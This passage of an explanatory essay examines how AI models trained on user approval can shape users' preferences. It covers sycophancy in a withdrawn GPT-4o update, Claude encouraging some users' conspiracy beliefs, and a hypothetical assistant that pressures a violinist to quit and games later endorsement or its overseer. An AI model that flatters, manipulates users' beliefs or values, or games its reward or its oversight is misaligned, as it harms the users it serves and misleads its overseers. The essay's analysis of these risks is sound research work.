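Users' ratings contributed to the mistake at two stages. During training, OpenAI had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down from ChatGPT users. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Before the launch, the company tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the users' response, a decision it later called wrong. Its launch checks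 did not include a test for sycophancy.

This is good evidence that immediate approval can mislead a developer about a real product, but weaker evidence about how much the thumbs-up reward contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. It published no measurements of whether the update changed what users believed or wanted.

Meta's developers had similar problems with immediate reactions. When Han and colleagues gave more weight to predicted heart reactions, the model's tone became noticeably more cheerful and its helpfulness scores fell. Their predictor also gave low scores to some correct refusals, because people rarely put a heart on a refusal. *CharacterFlywheel* tried predictors for five user reactions and kept two, a thumbs-up and whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes. It used these only to select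 training examples, and took its main reward from trained annotators' preferences. It describes reinforcement learning on user reactions as an open research question.

### How people rate conversations that may harm them

Sharma and colleagues looked for harm in about 1.5 million conversations people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. They used Claude to classify the conversations, so that no researcher read them. A conversation counted as potentially disempowering if it could lead the user to hold false beliefs, let the AI make value judgments for them, or hand it decisions that depend on their values.

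Severe cases were rare. Anthropic reports in its summary of the study that about one conversation in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort beliefs, one in 2,100 to distort value judgments, and one in 6,000 to distort actions. Claude seldom pressured people in these conversations. Users asked whether they were right, what to do or what to write, and usually accepted the answer.

To find out how people rated such conversations, the researchers classified more than 500,000 others in which the user had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They also looked for signs that the user had already been affected, such as saying they had sent a message Claude drafted.

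| Type of conversation | Share of thumbs-up compared with the average |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, value judgments or actions | Higher |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Higher |
| Signs of distorted value judgments | Lower |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | Lower |

The rows of the table describe different conversations, mostly with different people, and nobody in the study gave a second rating. The table therefore can't show whether people who approved at first came to regret it once they had acted. The low ratings in the last two rows are also partly a result of how the researchers identified those cases. They often looked for expressions of regret, such as "it wasn't me", and people who regret a conversation tend to rate it badly.

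The second row is more worrying for anyone who plans to reward later verdicts, because these users appeared to have adopted false beliefs and still rated the conversations well. In the main sample, the researchers found roughly 50 cases in which people had taken up conspiracy theories or similar ideas with Claude's encouragement. Some had ended relationships or lost money, yet most still held the belief. Using their verdicts at that point would mean rewarding the conversations that had misled them.

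This is field evidence that beliefs changed, but without a comparison group it can't show how much of the change Claude caused. There is less evidence about preferences. The main sample contained no clear case of a user whose value judgments had changed. Sharma and colleagues warn against taking this as good news, because their method detects such a change only if the user recognises it as harmful and tells Claude in the same conversation, so it would miss the former violinist.

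In the rated conversations, moderate and severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't tell whether this reflects a change in the models, in the people using them, or only in who chose to leave ratings. Anthropic says sycophancy has declined across generations of its models but has not disappeared.

### Training on later verdicts from real people

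None of the studies described here trained a system on verdicts that real people gave on its own outputs much later. Liang and colleagues trained on simulated hindsight and used real people only to test the result. Gebreegziabher and colleagues collected real second ratings but did not train a system on them. Tong and colleagues' Scientific Thinker comes closest, but its reward was based on citations of papers that people had written, so its own ideas had no effect on the verdicts it trained on.

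Developers have a commercial reason to reward AI for what people later endorse. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation of the withdrawn update, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said it would "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". It didn't say how it would measure this. The change should reduce flattery that people come to resent, but it would not remove the model's incentive to change what satisfies them.

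According to Han and colleagues, one practical reason developers still rely on quick reactions is that slower signals, such as whether a user keeps coming back, are harder to predict from a single reply. They chose hearts partly because hearts correlated with later use. New users whose share of first-day messages with a heart was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. But continued use is ambiguous, since people may return because the assistant has helped them or because they now find it hard to decide things without it.

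## When a changed preference should count

A year after the assistant talked them into leaving the orchestra, the violinist sincerely says that leaving was right. The developer has to decide whether to reward the assistant based on that answer. The formal objectives don't settle this, because a privileged reward requires someone to choose the standpoint, and ParetoUD avoids the choice by giving every possible self a veto. Philosophers and economists have suggested several ways to decide when a changed preference should count, and they disagree about people like the violinist.

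### Asking the person afterwards

The simplest answer is to trust the later self. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein took this approach to nudges, which are defaults, reminders and warnings that steer people's choices without removing any options. They said a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves". This works well when the person's goal stays the same. *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) gives the example of Luke, who has heart disease and wants to take his medicine but forgets. His doctor sends him reminders, and he is glad to get them.

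The test works less well when the nudge creates the preference. Mary's default health insurance is a cheap plan with limited cover, and she likes it. If the default had been an expensive plan with better cover, she would have liked that instead. Both defaults pass the test, so it can't show which one to choose. Sunstein thinks someone then has to ask directly which plan is better for Mary, or find out what informed people pick when they make an active choice. He also cites the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the broken hero loves Big Brother, as a reason to be uneasy about approval that the nudge produced.

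The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes a transformative experience as one that teaches people something they could learn only by having it and changes their core preferences. In *The Transformative Experience*, the philosopher L. A. Paul (2014) imagines having a single chance to become a vampire. All your friends and relatives have already become vampires and tell you it's amazing, but they are judging as vampires. A forecast that 90% of persuaded violinists will endorse leaving has the same weakness, because the predictor learned it from people who had already left.

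Asking what people want to want doesn't avoid the problem, because these higher-order preferences can change too, as *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience* (2021) points out. In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) conclude that the test gives no unique answer for transformative decisions, since people might be happy either way.

Pettigrew (2022) argues in *Nudging for changing selves* that the test can also give a wrong answer. His example is adapted from the philosopher Elizabeth Harman. Deborah has a virus. If she becomes pregnant now, her child will probably develop an aggressive cancer at about forty, but if she waits three months there is no risk. Once she has a child, she will love that particular child and prefer having had them to having had any other. So if she doesn't wait, she'll be glad she didn't, but this is a bad reason not to wait.

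Pettigrew adds that people who want to run their own lives may be glad they made a choice but resent having been nudged into it. The developer should therefore ask the violinist about the persuasion as well as about life without the orchestra. Some people, however, would have changed enough to approve of both.

### Wanting what is available

In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the fable in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to explain adaptive preferences, which people form when they stop wanting what they can't have, usually without noticing. Elster contrasted this with learning from experience and with deliberately training oneself to want something else. One way to tell adaptation from learning is to make the option available again. People tend to want it back if they had only adapted, but not if they had learned something about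 themselves.

For the violinist, this would mean offering them their old place and a lighter workload. If they accept, their endorsement was mostly a way of coping with the loss. If they decline, they may have learned that they prefer free evenings, or the persuasion may have worked thoroughly. The offer can therefore discredit an endorsement but can't prove that it should count.

The idea can also cast doubt on a person's earlier preference. Someone too frightened to board a plane may say they never wanted to travel, and that preference could itself be an adaptation to the fear. This gives the developer a reason that the approval figures alone didn't provide for treating the frightened flyer differently from the violinist. But to apply it, the developer has to know why each person held their original view.

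### Weighing earlier and later selves

Bykvist (2022), in *Wellbeing and Changing Attitudes Across Time*, considers someone who loved their adventurous youth and expected to like old age less, but who in old age prefers the quiet life. Suppose that when young they rate youth at 4 and old age at 1, and when old they rate youth at 1 and old age at 2. Bykvist would judge each period by the person's attitude while living it. Youth (4) was then better than old age (2), no matter when the question is asked.

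Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for Changing Selves*, applies similar reasoning to choices that will shape a person's preferences. On this view, a life should be judged by how the person feels while leading it, not by how they would have felt about it if they had never led it. By this standard, the violinist's early horror at leaving counts for little. If people who leave are happier with their lives than people who stay, leaving was better for them.

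Used as a training signal, this would be close to the real-time objective and would create the same incentive to influence people. Bykvist isn't proposing a training signal, though, and his argument assumes that all the attitudes are equally autonomous, rational and informed, which is disputed in the violinist's case.

Another option is to require approval both before and after the change. The violinist refused at first, so the persuasion would fail. But Pettigrew shows that even approval from both selves isn't enough. In his example, someone deciding whether to have a child values the two possible lives as follows:

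| When the person judges | Life without a child | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Before deciding | 120 | 128 |
| After becoming a parent | 8 | 12 |

Both selves prefer parenthood, but becoming a parent makes the person value either life far less. Pettigrew therefore scores each life by a weighted average of the values that the person's present and future selves in that life would give it. If the present self gets three quarters of the weight, parenthood scores ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99. The person's values wouldn't change without a child, so the childless life scores 120 and is the better choice. A nudge is legitimate only if it passes this calculation both before and after the person is nudged, with each self choosing its own weights.

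Suppose the violinist values playing at 12 and leaving at 4, but would value leaving at 20 after doing so. With the same weights, leaving scores 8 and playing scores 12, so the persuasion fails. But if the assistant could raise the later value of leaving from 20 to 40, leaving would score 13 and the persuasion would pass. An assistant rewarded by this score would gain a quarter of a point for every point it added to that later value.

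Derek Parfit's work suggests one way to limit this. He argued that what matters in survival is psychological connection, such as shared memories, intentions and character, and that it comes in degrees. People often give less weight to a future self they expect to have less in common with, so the approval of a drastically changed self would count for less. Pettigrew permits this discounting but doesn't require it. Many people have never settled on any weights. He thinks a government may nudge them only if it has strong evidence that they would have chosen weights that favour the nudge, because otherwise it would be using its power to shape its citizens' goals. He suggests that the same objection may apply to anyone with great power over a person's life. That could include the provider of an assistant that someone consults every day.

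### What an ideal judge would say

A developer could also ask what the violinist would think under better conditions. In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth described an ideal observer who knows all the relevant facts and is impartial and dispassionate. In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues say it is far from clear how to put either idea into practice.

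Better information may not produce agreement. Bykvist points out that what a well-informed, rational person cares about still depends on what kind of person they are. The violinist before leaving and the violinist a year later could both know everything relevant and still disagree. A philosopher could define the ideal judge as someone who cares only about what is truly valuable, but then the judge's attitudes would no longer help determine what is valuable.

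An adviser can also influence how someone reaches the ideal. In another of Sunstein's examples, Thomas is unsure about an operation with real benefits and real risks. He has the operation if his doctor recommends it and stresses what he could lose by refusing, but not if his doctor advises against it and stresses what he could lose by going ahead. The doctor can do either without saying anything false. An assistant that helped the violinist reflect would similarly have to choose which considerations to raise first and how much to say about each.

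Training would make this worse, because nobody can become fully informed and the developer would have to simulate someone who is. The developer could present the same arguments to simulated violinists in different orders, and ignore any conclusion that depended on the order. This would catch some steering, but not a bias present in every version.

### How the change came about

Nora Ammann, a researcher who works on AI and philosophy, judges a change in values by the process that produced it. *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* argues that AI systems should neither change people's values illegitimately nor prevent legitimate changes. In Ammann's examples, three people come to love jazz. The first suspects that jazz has something to offer, goes to concerts and gradually learns to enjoy it. The second joins a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love jazz. Both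 end up with the same preference, but only the first person directed the change and could have slowed or stopped it. The third picks up the taste from a recommendation system, which falls somewhere in between.

Whether the violinist's changed preference should count depends on what happened during those weeks, which the approval figures don't record. Three questions about the process are useful, though each has a weakness.

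The first test is whether the changed preference could have survived evidence against it. If the violinist still decided to leave after the assistant encouraged them to talk to other players with demanding jobs, their endorsement deserves more weight than if the assistant had kept them from those conversations.

The second is whether the person agreed to the change in advance. A flyer might ask an assistant to keep bringing up therapy even if they resist later, but the violinist gave no such permission. Prior consent is weaker when the change is transformative, because people can't know beforehand what they are agreeing to. Requiring prior consent would also leave out flyers who never ask for help.

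The third consideration is whether the person could reverse the change. The orchestra may still have a place for the violinist, but someone who no longer wants to play won't ask for it. Being able to reverse a change therefore protects people most while they are still being persuaded and part of them still objects.

An overseer can check much of this from the conversations themselves, without waiting a year for a verdict, so the reward no longer depends on the violinist's final opinion. As with MONA, though, the overseer would have to read the conversations together to notice gradual pressure. An assistant might also learn to mention the other side just often enough to satisfy the overseer.

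### How much answers change anyway

People also change their answers without anyone trying to persuade them. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including how many years of life they would gain, how many children depended on them and how many violent crimes they had committed. Each session had 60 choices, including six that appeared twice in every session. Participants could complete up to five sessions over about two weeks, and the analysis covers the 404 who completed at least three and passed the attention checks.

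When asked the same question repeatedly, people departed from their own usual answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the question. They were less consistent when the choice involved more trade-offs. If each answer varied independently at those rates, two of a person's answers to the same question would differ 11% to 32% of the time. The measure combines repeats within a session and across sessions, so it doesn't show how much of the variation came from time passing.

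Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple model to each person's choices in each session. Models from sessions further apart agreed slightly less, which suggests that some people were changing how they decided. The researchers then trained AI models to predict people's choices. One common method's error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people who were less stable than average in both their answers and their fitted models than for the 147 who were more stable in both. When a model was trained on a single session from one of the less stable people, its predictions generally got worse as that person answered more questions, and this trend was clear for three of the four training sessions.

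Many of the more stable participants relied on fewer features in later sessions. They may have been tired, or they may have worked out what mattered most to them. A developer would want to ignore changes caused by tiredness and learn from changes caused by reflection, but Keswani and colleagues conclude that a developer can't tell them apart from choices alone. They recommend also asking people for their reasons. This would help in the kidney case, but the violinist's reasons may have come from the assistant.

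The study lasted only days, and its participants were members of the public answering questions about imaginary patients, so it can't show how much people's views of their own lives change in a year. It does show that a developer can't assume the assistant caused every changed answer. To separate the assistant's influence from ordinary variation, the developer needs a comparison group.

### Governing how preferences form

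Two proposals from 2026 would regulate how AI affects people's preferences over time, instead of just satisfying the preferences people have. Kanwal and Tran suggest five constraints, on beliefs, options, inner conflict, later endorsement and the amount of influence.

Under the constraint on beliefs, people's factual errors about matters that shape their preferences must not be expected to grow. Of the five constraints, this is the closest to something a developer could train on, by quizzing users before and after a conversation and penalising the assistant if their answers got worse. This would stop the assistant from telling the violinist that most orchestral players ruin their health, but not from using true statements selectively. The constraint on options requires an assistant to keep people's choices open when it is unsure what they want, so it might suggest a term's leave from the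 orchestra instead of resignation.

The limit on influence compares a person's average expected preferences under the assistant with their average under a baseline, so it can miss large changes that cancel out. If an assistant was equally likely to make the violinist care much more or much less about music, the average might not move, and the assistant would pass. Kanwal and Tran leave open how to measure distances between preferences, how much change to allow and which baseline to use. A developer would need to settle all three before training on this limit.

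Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, study the opposite danger, in which an assistant holds people to their old values. In their mathematical model, a user has values V, and the assistant has an estimate M of those values that lags behind. The values that would work best in current social conditions are E. The user and the assistant's estimate change according to

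dV/dt = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

dM/dt = λ(V − M)

where α is how strongly the assistant pulls the user towards its estimate, w is how fast the user learns from society, and λ is how fast the assistant updates. If E moves at a steady speed v, the user ends up behind it by

v(α + λ)/(λw)

With the paper's default settings (α = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05), the lag is 40v, twice what it would be without the assistant. This is like the violinist's assistant continuing to plan evenings around rehearsals after the violinist has lost interest for their own reasons.

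The researchers suggest weakening the assistant's pull whenever V is far from E, and making the estimate update faster. E is given in the simulations, but a developer doesn't know it. To work it out, they would already have to know whether the violinist's values should move towards music or away from it, which is the question at issue. In one version of the model, assistants can also change E if they influence enough people, because E moves towards what people value. The model gives developers a good reason to keep an assistant's picture of its user up to date, but it doesn't give them a way to reward good changes.

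Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose an easier training signal, which is people's judgments of whether an assistant behaves as a good assistant should. Annotators already make similar judgments about whether responses are helpful and harmless. When someone faces a hard choice, a good assistant helps them make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best. It lets their values change through exploration and reflection but doesn't manipulate them.

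An assistant that spent weeks pressing a violinist to leave the orchestra would score badly by this standard, whatever the violinist said a year later. The assistant could tell someone afraid of flying about exposure therapy and answer questions, but it couldn't keep pressing, so some people who would have been grateful for the pressure would stay afraid. The standard would also require people to agree on what a good assistant does, and using assistants for years could change their views on that too.

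### What a verdict would have to record

A developer who still wants to use later verdicts needs to record more than a yes or no, starting with who gave each verdict. The violinist knows what life without the orchestra is like, but the persuasion may have shaped their answer. A musician who has never used the assistant can give an independent view but hasn't lived with the result. Combining their answers into one score would hide any disagreement between them.

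The second consideration is when the person made the judgment. The developer should ask the violinist before the first conversation, during the weeks of persuasion and after a year, and repeat some questions within a few days to see how much the answers vary on their own. The early refusal then stays on record and can count against the assistant.

The third is how much contact the person had with the system before judging. This includes how often they used it, how long ago they stopped, whether they discussed the orchestra with it and whether they saw a forecast of their own approval. Some effects might fade after a month without the assistant, but the political experiments suggest that others would last longer.

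The last consideration is how the person's life compares with the alternative. The endorsement rates for persuasion and plain advice don't show which life is better. The developer could randomly assign people to one kind of help or the other and ask both groups to judge both lives. If people who left and people who stayed each prefer the choice they made, they are in the same position as Mary with her two insurance plans, and their judgments can't settle which advice the assistant should have given.
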